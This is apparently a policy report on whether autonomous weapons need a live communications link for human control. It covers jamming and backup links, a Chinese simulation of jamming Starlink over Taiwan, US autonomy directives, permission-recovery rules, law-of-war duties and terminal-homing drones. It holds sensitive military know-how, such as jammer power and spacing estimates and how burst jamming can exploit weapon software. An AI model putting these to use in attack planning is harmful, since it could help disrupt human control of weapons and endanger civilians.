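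Under mission command, subordinates decide how to carry out a task, guided by the commander's intent, which is the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. NATO and British doctrine adopt this approach. The US Army's definition, quoted in War on the Rocks, lists competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent and mission-type orders. A mission-type order explains what to achieve and why, and leaves most of the method to the subordinate.

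Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn so that a supply convoy can cross. The radio fails, and enemy artillery destroys the bridge. The instruction to hold the bridge is now useless, but the lieutenant knows the convoy still has to cross, so the platoon can look for a ford and send someone back to guide the trucks to it.

Prussian officers developed the idea in the nineteenth century, before radio, when a rider might need hours to deliver an order. Armies have long fought partly out of contact with headquarters, and people did not generally see this as a loss of human control. But a person was still present to decide on each attack.

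### Backup links and deliberate silence

US forces prepare for lost links by writing a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication. For a long-range drone, the primary link might be a broadband satellite and the alternate a relay aircraft. The contingency might be high-frequency (HF) radio, whose signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can cross an ocean without a satellite. The emergency means might be only a one-way broadcast that orders the drone home.

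Each method on the list usually carries less information than the one above it. A standard HF channel, 3 kilohertz wide, carries about 10 kilobits per second at best, so a coarse 12-kilobyte photograph would take about 10 seconds to send at that rate. A person could use such a channel to approve or refuse an attack on a parked missile launcher, but not to steer a drone into a moving truck.

If each of the four links failed 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be down together less than 1 per cent of the time. Real failures are less independent, because a missile that hits a headquarters can destroy the antennas for several links, and GPS jamming can desynchronise several radios at once.

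Three US Air Force majors, Phillips, Taylor and Vincent, argue that an enemy need not cut every link. In *Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology*, which they wrote as staff college students, they expect China to make American command too cumbersome to keep up. China would quietly enter networks and alter data until operators stopped trusting their systems, and it would disrupt the faster links so that commanders had to rely on the slower ones.

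Short bursts of jamming may also serve an enemy better than constant jamming. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, points out in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that bursts can be cheaper and harder to locate. They also give the enemy some influence over when a weapon regains contact, and so over what its software allows it to do then.

Forces sometimes restrict their own transmissions so that the enemy cannot find the source, a practice called emission control. A commentary in C4ISRNET argues that constant communication now invites attacks on command posts, and that leaders should state their intent in advance and then stay off the air. A weapon whose crew has switched off its transmitter may be as isolated as one the enemy has jammed, but the crew can switch the transmitter back on.

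A drone that transmits nothing can still receive an order to attack or turn back, because a radio receiver gives off almost nothing that an enemy can detect. The order can come from a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away. But the silent drone can't send video to its operator, which is a serious loss if the target is moving or there are civilians near it.

### Can a machine follow intent?

In 2025 Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point proposed giving drones a version of commander's intent. His article for the Modern War Institute describes a ground unit that sends drones to look for enemy equipment and loses contact with them because of jamming. The drones then work through instructions stored before take-off:

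1. The crew has loaded a ranked list of enemy equipment and the areas where it might be.
2. When the link fails, each drone visits these areas in order and runs object-recognition software on its video.
3. If the software finds something on the list, the drone calculates the object's coordinates from its own estimated position, without GPS if necessary.
4. The drone flies back to where it lost contact and on towards its operator until the link returns. It then sends the coordinates and receives new orders.

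People can then decide whether to fire artillery at the coordinates. Corbett defers to existing policy on whether a drone may use its own weapon. His example therefore supports using machines that search without a link, and he treats jamming as a delay in the human decision.

Some targets escape during the delay. If a drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour finds a missile launcher 10 kilometres beyond the point where it lost contact, it needs at least six minutes to fly back and report it. A launcher that moves every few minutes may have left by then, but a supply depot will still be there.

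Corbett's drones may not receive a commander's intent in the full sense. He concentrates on one part of it, the key tasks, because these are the easiest for people to translate into instructions for a machine. But knowing the purpose of the order let the lieutenant give up on the bridge and look for a ford. A drone with only a ranked list cannot work out that the list no longer serves its purpose. For example, its software will still recognise a launcher as a target after the crew has surrendered.

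Current language models can reason about a written purpose, so later machines may overcome this limit. It would still be hard to predict how they would apply a general's order in a situation that testers had not foreseen.

Phillips and colleagues would delegate much more. They argue that China could cut off forward command posts as well as headquarters, and that the United States should therefore develop fully autonomous weapons. In their design, surveillance aircraft with powerful processors would become automated command posts. These aircraft would apply the commander's objectives and rules of engagement, choose targets and direct other aircraft to them.

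But an automated command post has to communicate with the aircraft it directs. A person within range could use the same local links, and if jamming cuts them, the command post cannot direct anything. The remaining argument for removing the human is speed, which would apply even without jamming. Phillips and colleagues also accept that a system learning during the war might at first kill more civilians than human planners would. They expect it to improve much faster than people do, but their graph of this improvement is hypothetical.

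Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, raised a more basic difficulty in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). He called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether giving decisions to algorithms was "fundamentally irreconcilable" with it. A captain has reasons to trust a lieutenant that don't apply to software. They have trained together, and the lieutenant can explain the plan back to the captain before leaving, to catch misunderstandings. The lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order, and can face a court martial for committing a crime.

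Officers misread orders too, especially when tired or afraid, and engineers can test software on thousands of simulated cases. These are good reasons to use machines for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as recognising a particular radar, but weaker reasons to let them guess what a commander would have wanted. An officer's mistake usually affects one platoon, while an error in shared software can recur in every drone that runs it. Phillips and colleagues suggest that commanders could answer for such errors under the existing US directive, but a court might then have to judge a commander for a choice that no person made.

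Armies also have reasons other than jamming to want machines that need less supervision. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command describes an army programme, Command of Robotic Systems, that tries to fit robots into the cycle of "intent, trust and understanding" so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating them.

### Chinese and Russian plans to cut links

China plans to attack its enemy's networks early in a war. Dahm (2024) told a US congressional commission that Chinese planners consider control of information critical from the start. He said they have copied an American method of leaving the enemy "deaf, dumb, and blind" and then destroying the isolated forces with long-range precision weapons.

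China needs working links of its own to do this, because it must find ships and aircraft and pass their positions to missile crews. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* infers from the appearance of the vehicles shown in Beijing that most were for relaying and jamming signals. Some combined communications equipment with drones, apparently a lesson from the war in Ukraine. China therefore seems to expect attacks on its links and to be preparing backups.

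Russia has combined attacks on networks with invasions. Tsirlis writes that cyberattacks shut down Georgian government websites as Russian tanks crossed the border in 2008. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on the morning of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Tsirlis also reports that Russia has jammers with ranges of several hundred kilometres on vehicles, helicopters and ships.

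Ukraine recovered quickly from the loss of its modems because thousands of Starlink terminals arrived within days. A surprise attack on communications probably works best in the first hours, before the defender has changed equipment. However, those hours may matter most in a short war.

### From Ukraine to the western Pacific

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, as the focus of China's military. Several of the links that work in Ukraine would not reach far enough there. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, too far for the fibre on a small drone. Guam, the main US base in the region, is about 2,750 kilometres from Taipei. Two aircraft at 12,000 metres can have a line of sight of about 900 kilometres, so a chain of radio links from Guam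 to Taipei would need at least three relay aircraft.

Distance also limits jammers. The horizon limits a jammer on a 50-metre coastal hill to about 42 kilometres against a drone flying 10 metres above the sea. For a jammer on an aircraft at 12,000 metres, the limit is about 460 kilometres, but the signal weakens with distance. The signal from a 1,000-watt jammer 400 kilometres from the drone arrives no stronger than the signal from a 10-watt relay 40 kilometres away, if their antennas have equal gains. Spreading the relay's signal over 100 times the bandwidth would then leave the jamming 20 decibels below the relay's signal. Jammers far from the fighting can thus disrupt weak or distant links, but a link to a nearby protected relay may survive.

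At sea, even brief contact with the operator can greatly reduce the area a missile has to search. Suppose a missile flies 1,000 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour towards a ship that can travel at 55. During the 67-minute flight, the ship could move 61 kilometres in any direction, so the missile would have to search almost 12,000 square kilometres. If it receives one update on the ship's position when the ship is 100 kilometres away, the search area shrinks by 99 per cent, to about 120 square kilometres.

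A Pacific war might also leave less time to adapt. Russian drone units were still struggling three weeks after they lost Starlink, and a landing on Taiwan might succeed or fail in that time. Evidence from Ukraine that armies eventually find another link is therefore less reassuring about the opening phase of a war over Taiwan.

### Jamming Starlink over Taiwan

A Chinese study from November 2025, *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), modelled many small airborne jammers to estimate roughly how much equipment it would take to jam Starlink over Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the team judged jamming from the ground insufficient because a terminal can switch to another satellite within seconds.

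*Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Pearls and Irritations, says the simulation used the real movements of Starlink satellites over eastern China for 12 hours. The researchers placed a grid of virtual jammers at an altitude of 20 kilometres, spaced 5 to 9 kilometres apart, and tried different transmitting powers with wide and narrow beams. They then calculated whether a terminal at each point on the ground would still receive a usable signal.

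In the best result, 400-watt jammers with narrow beams, placed 7 kilometres apart, each suppressed Starlink over an average of 38.5 square kilometres. Dividing Taiwan's area of about 36,000 square kilometres by that figure gives 935 jammers. With cheaper 200-watt jammers 5 kilometres apart, the total rises to about 2,000.

This approach works because the jammer is high up. A jammer 20 kilometres above a terminal is 25 times closer than a satellite at 500 kilometres, so with equal effective power its signal arrives 625 times (28 decibels) stronger. The terminal's antenna also rejects signals from overhead less than signals from near the horizon.

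The figure of 935 is a minimum because it includes no spares and ignores mountains and future improvements to Starlink. A grid with 7-kilometre spacing has one jammer for every 49 square kilometres, so if each suppresses only 38.5 of those, about a fifth of the area stays connected. Closing the gaps would take more jammers. The team called its results preliminary because it had no measurements of how well Starlink's terminals reject interference.

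Keeping the jammers in the air would also be difficult. Unmanned Airspace's *Chinese researchers simulate jamming of Starlink satellites* notes that the simulation assumes no active Taiwanese air defence. The Maritime Executive's *Study* adds that China would need air superiority. Taiwan's Patriot missiles can reach an altitude of 20 kilometres, and a jammer that transmits 400 watts is easy to locate. But Taiwan could run out of missiles before shooting down 935 cheap aircraft.

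The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American group, considers the number of drones less daunting. In a note on Sankaran's *Study shows how China could jam Elon Musk's Starlink satellites* (2025), it points out that many drone shows use more than 1,000 drones and that a recent one used nearly 16,000. But show drones carry lights for a few minutes at low altitude. A jammer that turns half its electricity into radio waves would use 9.6 kilowatt-hours in 12 hours. That would require almost 40 kilograms of lithium batteries, not counting the power needed to fly, so jamming drones would have to be much larger than show drones or burn fuel.

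The foundation also objects that China could jam from ships, uncrewed boats or space, and this objection is stronger. Gu and colleagues modelled only the signals coming down from the satellites, but Russia's jammers in Ukraine drown out the signals going up. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (Jia, Ying and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single satellite, even with a large antenna, cannot easily separate a terminal's signal from that of a jammer close to the terminal. China could put such jammers on ships near Taiwan and need fewer aircraft.

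Chinese researchers have tested jamming in the field as well as in simulation. *LEO Satellite Downlink Distributed Jamming Optimization Method* (2024) reports experiments near Xi'an in which they jammed a Chinese satellite constellation in low orbit, aiming to cover at least 90 per cent of the target area. China controls those satellites and nobody was shooting at the jammers, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well jamming would work in a war over Taiwan.

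China might not need to jam Starlink over the whole island to protect an invasion fleet. By the simulation's best figure, 100 jammers would cover 3,850 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 35 kilometres. A drone flying towards the centre at 160 kilometres an hour would lose Starlink 13 minutes before arriving, and a missile at 900 kilometres an hour just over two minutes before. Ships can move several kilometres in 13 minutes but little in two, so the jamming would hinder slow drones more than fast missiles.

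### Attacks on the satellites themselves

Destroying satellites is a poor way to disable Starlink. The constellation has more than 10,000, so shooting down even a tenth of them would take at least 1,000 successful interceptions. The Maritime Executive quotes Chinese researchers who wrote in 2022 that Starlink "lacks a clear functional center". Each hit would also scatter debris that endangers everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 test, it created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

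Older military networks are easier targets because they rely on a few large satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator. An enemy who disabled one could cut off every drone that depended on it. A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites of both kinds through radiation, but it would also damage the attacker's own and might start a nuclear war.

Attacking Starlink's software may be more practical. In July 2026 *Der Spiegel*, *The Insider* and *Le Monde* published an investigation based on secret documents from meetings between Chinese and Russian military researchers. Rzeczpospolita's *Zamach na Starlink. Rosja testuje chińską broń na Ukrainie* (2026) reports that the two countries were working on scenarios for attacking the network. According to PC Format's *Chiny i Rosja planują pozbycie się Starlinka* (2026), Chinese researchers presented a multi-stage plan that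 included malware and armed action in orbit.

A plan discussed at a meeting does not prove that either country could carry it out. But the accidental software fault of July 2025 interrupted Starlink worldwide, faster than any number of missiles could. An attack might cause a similar outage until SpaceX repaired the damage.

### Under water

Undersea weapons are the hardest case for human control, because seawater blocks most radio waves even when no enemy interferes. At frequencies below about 100 megahertz, the loss is roughly:

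loss (decibels per metre) ≈ 0.0345 × √f

- f is the frequency in hertz, for seawater of ordinary saltiness.

At 30 megahertz, the bottom of the band that army radios use, a signal loses about 190 decibels per metre of seawater. At 20 kilohertz, it loses about 5 decibels per metre, so a submarine near the surface can still receive text from a very powerful station on land. At 76 hertz, the frequency the US Navy used until 2004 to reach deeper submarines, the loss is 30 decibels over 100 metres. But the transmitting antennas were tens of kilometres long, sending a few letters took minutes, and the submarines could not reply at that frequency.

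Sound travels much further than radio in water, at about 1,500 metres per second. A question and answer over 10 kilometres take about 13 seconds, and an acoustic modem at that distance carries a few kilobits per second in good conditions. A person could approve an attack over such a link, but each transmission may reveal the weapon or its operator, and an enemy can jam the link with noise.

As in the air, a cable solves the problem over short distances. Submarine crews have long steered heavy torpedoes over tens of kilometres through a wire that unwinds behind the weapon. A weapon that patrols for weeks, hundreds of kilometres from its base, cannot trail a wire. It can rise and put up an antenna, but rising from 100 metres at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds, and a submarine moving at 20 knots travels half a kilometre in that time. Surfacing to ask permission is therefore more practical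 before attacking a ship in harbour than while pursuing a submarine.

Navies have already accepted some undersea weapons that attack without a communications link. A modern sea mine can wait on the seabed for months and explode when its sensors detect a ship with a particular magnetic field and sound. The US Navy's Cold War Captor mine released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. Captor seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon used in this report, although the US directive on autonomy excludes mines.

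Strictly speaking, none of this supports the denial premise, because no enemy has cut the link. But a navy that wants to hunt submarines with uncrewed weapons far from any crew still faces the choice that advocates of autonomy describe. It can let the weapons attack within limits set in advance, or leave the decision to a person and lose many of the targets.

### Missions graded by the likely loss of the link

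The table runs from missions in which the link is likely to last to those in which it is not.

| Mission | Likely links | Likely loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a base or ship at close range | Cable or short-range radio | Seldom, since the crew is beside the weapon |
| Front-line attacks within about 20 km | Fibre or relay drone | When the fibre breaks or the relay is lost |
| Strikes 50–200 km behind a land front | Mesh network or satellite | Often near a defended target, sometimes earlier |
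| Attacks on ships in the western Pacific | Satellite, relay aircraft or HF radio | Probably near the fleet; perhaps for hours early in a war |
| Hunting mobile launchers deep inside China or Russia | Satellite | Repeatedly, and perhaps for most of the search |
| Hunting submarines far from any crew | Sound, or radio after surfacing | Most of the time, without enemy action |

Losing the link matters less when the target is a bridge or an airfield, because the weapon can fly to stored coordinates. The two hunting missions are harder because the crew may not know where the target is when the link fails. The launcher hunt is also harder to assess than the other missions, because no public evidence shows how long a satellite link would last over Chinese or Russian air defences.

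The grading depends on the war as well as the weapon. Most of Ukraine's drone missions belong in the first three rows, while a US force defending Taiwan from Guam and Japan would have far more missions in the last three.

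## Whether human control needs a live link

People control an attack in at least three ways: they choose the target, watch the attack, and call it off if something is wrong. These acts need different amounts of communication at different times, and a crew that expects to lose contact with its weapon can make some decisions beforehand. The control premise, that human control of an attack needs a working link at the moment of attack, does not account for such decisions.

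To choose a target, a person needs information about it and a way to enter the choice into the weapon. The person can have both before launch. If a reconnaissance drone has filmed a parked truck, the crew can enter the truck's position into an attack drone that has no datalink. The crew needs a link during the flight only if they have to find the truck through the attack drone's own camera, and then only until someone has marked the truck on the screen.

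To watch an attack, an operator needs a signal from the battlefield until the attack is over. Calling it off requires a signal from the operator that reaches the weapon while it can still turn away. These signals can run through different machines. If the attack drone's video failed, a second drone might still film an ambulance approaching, and the operator could then radio the attack drone to break off.

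Nobody can call back an artillery shell or an unguided bomb. If human control required a working link until impact, armies would have had no control over most of the weapons they have ever fired. Someone who thinks control does require a link could fairly reply that a shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may fly for an hour, so the decision to launch it may be out of date when it strikes. But that objection doesn't apply to a drone that flies only briefly without a link.

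### How much data each act needs

Live video needs the most data, roughly 2 megabits per second for a compressed picture good enough to steer by. Scharre estimated that the CODE programme's limit of 50 kilobits per second, a fortieth of that, is enough for a snapshot every other second.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres between two such snapshots, too far for a person to steer it into a moving truck. But if the drone has a tracker, the person can mark the truck in a snapshot and let the drone steer. Atherton describes low bandwidth as turning people from pilots into supervisors of machines, but a supervisor with snapshots can still choose every target.

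An order to abort could be a single bit, but the message also needs an address and a code proving that it came from the crew, since otherwise the enemy could stop every attack by faking it. A 256-bit message would take 0.005 seconds to send at 50 kilobits per second. At 100 bits per second it would take 2.6 seconds, during which the drone would fly 71 metres.

An order to turn a drone away is very hard to jam if it is sent slowly. At a fixed power and bandwidth, a transmitter sending 100 bits per second instead of 2 million can send each bit for 20,000 times as long, which gains 43 decibels against jamming. In free space, a jammer that could block the faster signal from 2 kilometres away would have to come within 14 metres to block the slower one. An enemy may therefore cut off a pilot's video long before it can block the order, though the order is useful only if somebody can still see a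 reason to give it.

Designers can use this small message as either a veto or a permission. If the drone attacks unless the crew tells it to stop, jamming blocks the veto and the attack goes ahead. Jamming stops the attack if the drone needs to keep receiving permission. The better design depends on whether the crew has more to fear from a mistaken attack or a missed one.

### Deciding before the link fails

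Before a weapon loses its link, a person can authorise it to attack a particular target, such as the bridge at certain coordinates. They can also authorise it to attack a type of target within a set area and time, such as tanks in a certain valley until noon, without choosing a particular tank.

Four weapons show how much such an order can leave undecided. The last column applies the definitions in the US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

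| Weapon | What a person decides before launch | What the weapon decides | US class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates | The place to hit | How to get there | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile locked on before launch | The object to hit | How to follow it | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering weapon that attacks any radar of a given type | The type, area and time | Which radar to hit, and when | Autonomous |
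| Drone sent to search a road for vehicles | The road, the time and a broad type | Which vehicles to hit, and when | Autonomous |

A person has clearly chosen the target of both the cruise missile and the locked-on missile, and neither needs a link after launch. If the target is a rocket launcher that drives away, the cruise missile hits the empty field it left or whatever has parked there since, while the locked-on missile follows the launcher, even into a village.

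Some missiles lock on only after launch. The operator chooses a target and fires the missile towards it, and the seeker has to find it on arrival. The directive still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Keeping other objects out of view becomes harder the longer the missile flies. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 0.8 square kilometres after one minute and within 79 square kilometres after ten. A seeker that searches the larger area may find a different tank or a tractor instead.

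People disagree most about weapons that hunt radars. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives on their source. Its defenders can argue that a military radar can be identified by its transmissions, since almost nothing civilian sends the same signal. They can add that a fighter pilot on a mission against air defences gets much the same order, to destroy radars of certain types in a certain area until a certain time.

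But the pilot then decides whether to attack each radar, and may leave one alone because it stands next to a block of flats. Nobody makes that decision for each radar the Harpy attacks. The commander could decide in advance for a whole area of empty desert, where any radar would be a lawful target with no civilians nearby. In a city, the commander would be authorising attacks without knowing how many radars there are or who lives beside them. The disagreement is about whether a commander who chooses a type of target has also chosen every target of that type, and the answer seems to depend on how much the commander knows about the area.

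Under the US distinction between a specific group of targets and a general class, a weapon's classification also depends on what the operator knows about the targets when sending it. If reconnaissance has found a battery of three radars and an operator sends the weapon against that battery, the weapon is attacking a group that a person selected. It could count as semi-autonomous if procedures keep other radars out of its view. If the operator sends the same weapon to look for any radar of that model, it is acting autonomously, even if it hits the same three.

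A person thus no longer chooses the target when a weapon may attack something that no person has identified. This applies to the radar hunter on an open-ended search, and even more to the drone searching a road. A truck emits no identifying signal like a radar's, so the software must judge from its appearance whether it is military. The category "vehicles" also includes buses and ambulances, and the commander cannot know who will drive along the road in the next hour.

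A person can choose a known target without a live link at the moment of attack. If the target is unknown at launch and control means choosing that specific object, the premise that control needs a live link is nearly right, because someone needs a link at some point between when the weapon finds the target and when it attacks. If authorising a type of target in advance counts as control, the premise is wrong even for targets unknown at launch.

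### What a weapon does when its link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a weapon is programmed to do if it loses contact with its operator. The crew or the manufacturer sets it before take-off, and each option has a different drawback.

| Behaviour | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone, and a later human decision | The attack, and perhaps the crew's hiding place if the enemy follows the drone |
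| Circle | The chance for a person to resume the attack | Battery, surprise and safety from gunfire |
| Continue to the chosen target | The attack, and the human choice of target | The chance to call it off |
| Abort, by disarming or crashing in an empty place | The safety of people near the target | The attack, and usually the drone |
| Search for a target | The chance of hitting something | The human choice of target |

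A weapon is autonomous, as the term is used here, only if it searches and then attacks what it finds. A drone can instead search without attacking and bring the coordinates back to its crew, as Corbett's would.

Crews can combine these behaviours. A drone that has ten minutes of battery left and needs six to fly home can circle for four minutes and then return. The right response depends on when the link fails. If the pilot has already marked a truck as the target, the drone can carry on, and if not, it can circle or turn back. The crew can also set rules by location, such as requiring the drone to abort near a hospital but letting it continue over a minefield. Many small attack drones cannot land safely with a live warhead, so they may return by disarming the warhead and dropping into a field near the crew.

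Drones that respond predictably to losing contact help the enemy. If every drone turns back, a jammer protects the area around it for as long as it transmits. If every drone circles instead, gunners know to wait where the jamming begins. Letting drones continue to a target that a person has marked avoids both problems, which helps explain why Ukrainian crews have adopted terminal homing.

### The US rules on lost communications

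The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could finish its attack on a truck its operator had already selected, but could not select and attack another. Amendments in 2017 updated only titles and references.

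The 2023 directive has no such sentence. The omission matters less than it may seem, because the 2012 rule was only a condition for avoiding a special review. A weapon that did not meet it could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding. With a few exceptions, mainly for defence, the 2023 text requires a similar review of any weapon meant to act autonomously in at least one mode, such as a drone that hunts for new targets after losing its link.

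The 2012 text directly instructed designers to consider what the weapon would do without its link. The 2023 text drops that instruction, so the review applies only once someone notices that a lost-link setting amounts to an autonomous mode.

The later text is stricter in another respect. The 2012 directive required weapons to complete attacks within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the attack or get further input from its operator. If the link is down, it must end the attack. But a weapon still within its limits does not have to stop just because it has lost contact.

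The exceptions for defence have also grown. In 2012, weapons that select targets under human supervision were exempt from the special review if they protected a manned base or the manned vehicle or ship that carried them. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended the exemption to weapons stationed away from the base, and to the protection of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. A supervisor far from the weapon can stop it only while the link works.

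Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). This seems right, at least for the definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but that text defines an operator as a person. Neither version requires a human in the loop, and in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) set out to correct the common belief that one is required.

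On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes another order, which required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models and implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

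Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the hurry. In a letter to Hegseth, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. He also feared that enemies might provoke such incidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

### Permissions that shrink fast and return slowly

Burak Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute discusses one form of such manipulation. Oktenli starts with what a weapon's software is permitted to do without fresh human input, which for a drone might include navigating, tracking a target, and attacking within limits a commander has approved. If the drone's datalink drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke obscures its camera, well-designed software withdraws the permission to attack.

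When conditions improve, it is difficult to decide how soon to restore a weapon's permissions. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The link may flicker back, or the camera may get a clear view for a few seconds. If one good reading is enough to restore full permission, the enemy can exploit this with short bursts of jamming.

Engineers use the same principle in thermostats. A heating system set to 20 degrees might start at 19 and stop at 21, so that it doesn't switch on and off every few seconds as the temperature hovers around 20. For a weapon, Oktenli proposes a process in four parts:

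1. For each kind of action, the designers state what evidence the weapon needs, such as a reliable position, a recent view of the target and a working sensor.
2. When a required piece of evidence fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. It regains it only after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, or a separate source or an operator has confirmed it.
3. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation or the software version then changes, the weapon has to qualify again.
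4. Testers try to trick the weapon into recovering too early, and record its permissions throughout the attack.

Suppose an enemy jams for five seconds, pauses for ten and repeats. A weapon that regains permission to attack after one second of clear signal may attack during nine of every 15 seconds, while one that needs 20 uninterrupted seconds never regains it. The longer wait prevents the enemy from switching the permission on and off, but it also lets a jammer hold the weapon back while transmitting only a third of the time.

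A link that works for only ten seconds at a time can still carry a new human decision. At 50 kilobits per second, the weapon can send a snapshot in two seconds, and an operator who judges it in five can reply before the link drops. However, an enemy who learned this would leave the link open for less time.

Oktenli wants the waiting time to vary by weapon. A gun defending a base against a mass of incoming drones might have to regain permission to attack quickly, while a loitering weapon near civilians should wait longer. While it waits, a weapon could still navigate, track its target, relay messages or fly to a safe area. This is part of Oktenli's reply to the objection that an enemy could shield areas from attack by jamming constantly. The weapon might also still be allowed to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them.

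The Pentagon already requires tests against jamming and decoys, and Oktenli argues that it should also require testers to measure how a weapon's permissions change over time. The proposal includes no trial results, and the waiting times could be hard to set well. It would apply equally to a drone following a marked truck and one that picks its own trucks. It can stop a weapon from acting on poor evidence, but it does not settle whether a person or the software should have chosen the target.

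### When the decision is an hour old

The most serious objection to prior authorisation is that the facts can change after the person decides. Civilians may gather beside a targeted truck, or its crew may climb out with their hands up, and without a communications link nobody can stop the weapon.

How much this matters depends on the delay and the place. Suppose civilians arrive at the parked truck about once every two hours, at random times, and then stay there. If the drone loses contact 36 seconds before impact, the chance that someone has arrived since the pilot last saw the truck is about 0.5 per cent. If it loses contact an hour before impact, the chance is about 39 per cent. Both figures would be much higher on a busy street. At a radar site inside a fenced military base, even an hour's delay might make little difference. Commanders can make authorisations expire sooner where civilians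 are likely to appear.

The law of war judges an attack by what the attacker could know beforehand. Maxime Nijs of Ghent University discusses this in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), using a case in which one side sends GPS-guided drones against a military headquarters and jamming diverts one into a block of flats. Nijs concludes that the attacker has not broken the rule against targeting civilians, because it aimed at the headquarters. By the same reasoning, a commander who took proper care is not guilty of targeting civilians who arrived after the link failed, even if the attack kills them.

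Nijs argues that attackers must account for jamming they know or should know about when they estimate what an attack will achieve. They may also have to make their weapons resistant to jamming where feasible, for instance by adding a second means of navigation. A commander who expects to lose the link should then also have to consider, before launch, what could change while nobody can intervene.

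Another rule, in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is harder to reconcile with a lost link. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Without a link, the weapon cannot alert the person who ordered the attack to either problem. An army could therefore escape the duty by sending out weapons that cannot report back, unless the duty to take precautions before launch also covers the decision to do without a link.

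Software on the weapon can supply some of the missing information. A drone approaching the marked truck could break off if its camera shows people beside the truck, or if its tracker can no longer confirm that it is following the same truck. Such a drone can react to changes without choosing a target, because it uses new evidence only to cancel an attack that a person ordered. It will make mistakes, and the enemy can exploit this safeguard by parking an ambulance next to the truck. If the drone breaks off wrongly, though, the attacker usually loses only the drone and misses the target.

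Surrender is harder for software to handle. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he was giving up, and its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone to their lines. The crew could interpret his gestures and decide to trust him only because they were watching. A bridge or an unattended radar cannot surrender, so losing the link matters most when the weapon is aimed at people. People are much better protected when a human last checked the target shortly before impact than when the weapon is acting on an hour-old order.

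The commander of the drone searching a road, by contrast, never decided to attack the car that turns onto it 40 minutes later, and a shorter delay would not mean that a human had chosen that target. The commander would need either a live link to judge the car when it appears or a reason, known in advance, to believe that every vehicle on that road is a lawful target.

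## Drones that home on a target a human has chosen

In 2025 a Ukrainian drone team wanted to drive Russian drone pilots out of some abandoned warehouses in Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones there. For the third attempt, a pilot known as Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator checked the building against a map, locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

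The alternatives premise holds that a weapon without a link is useless unless it can choose its own targets. This example counts against the premise, because two people had chosen the building and the drone hit it without a link. But it was only one hit, on a wall, and its weight as evidence depends on how often homing works and how far from the target a pilot can hand over control.

### How a drone follows a marked object

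Designs differ, but terminal homing generally works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone by video until the target is on the screen, places a cursor over it and flips a switch.
2. Software stores the appearance of the marked patch of the picture. In the next frame it looks near the same place for the patch that matches best, and it repeats this many times a second.
3. The software keeps updating the stored appearance, because the target grows and turns as the drone approaches.
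4. A second program steers the drone towards the tracked patch, correcting for wind and for the target's movement.
5. If nothing matches well enough, the drone has lost track. It then does whatever its makers or crew have set, such as flying straight on or breaking off.

None of these steps requires the software to identify the object, so a simple tracker can follow a truck or a haystack. Some modules add a neural network, and CSIS describes one that keeps updating the target's outline as the target moves.

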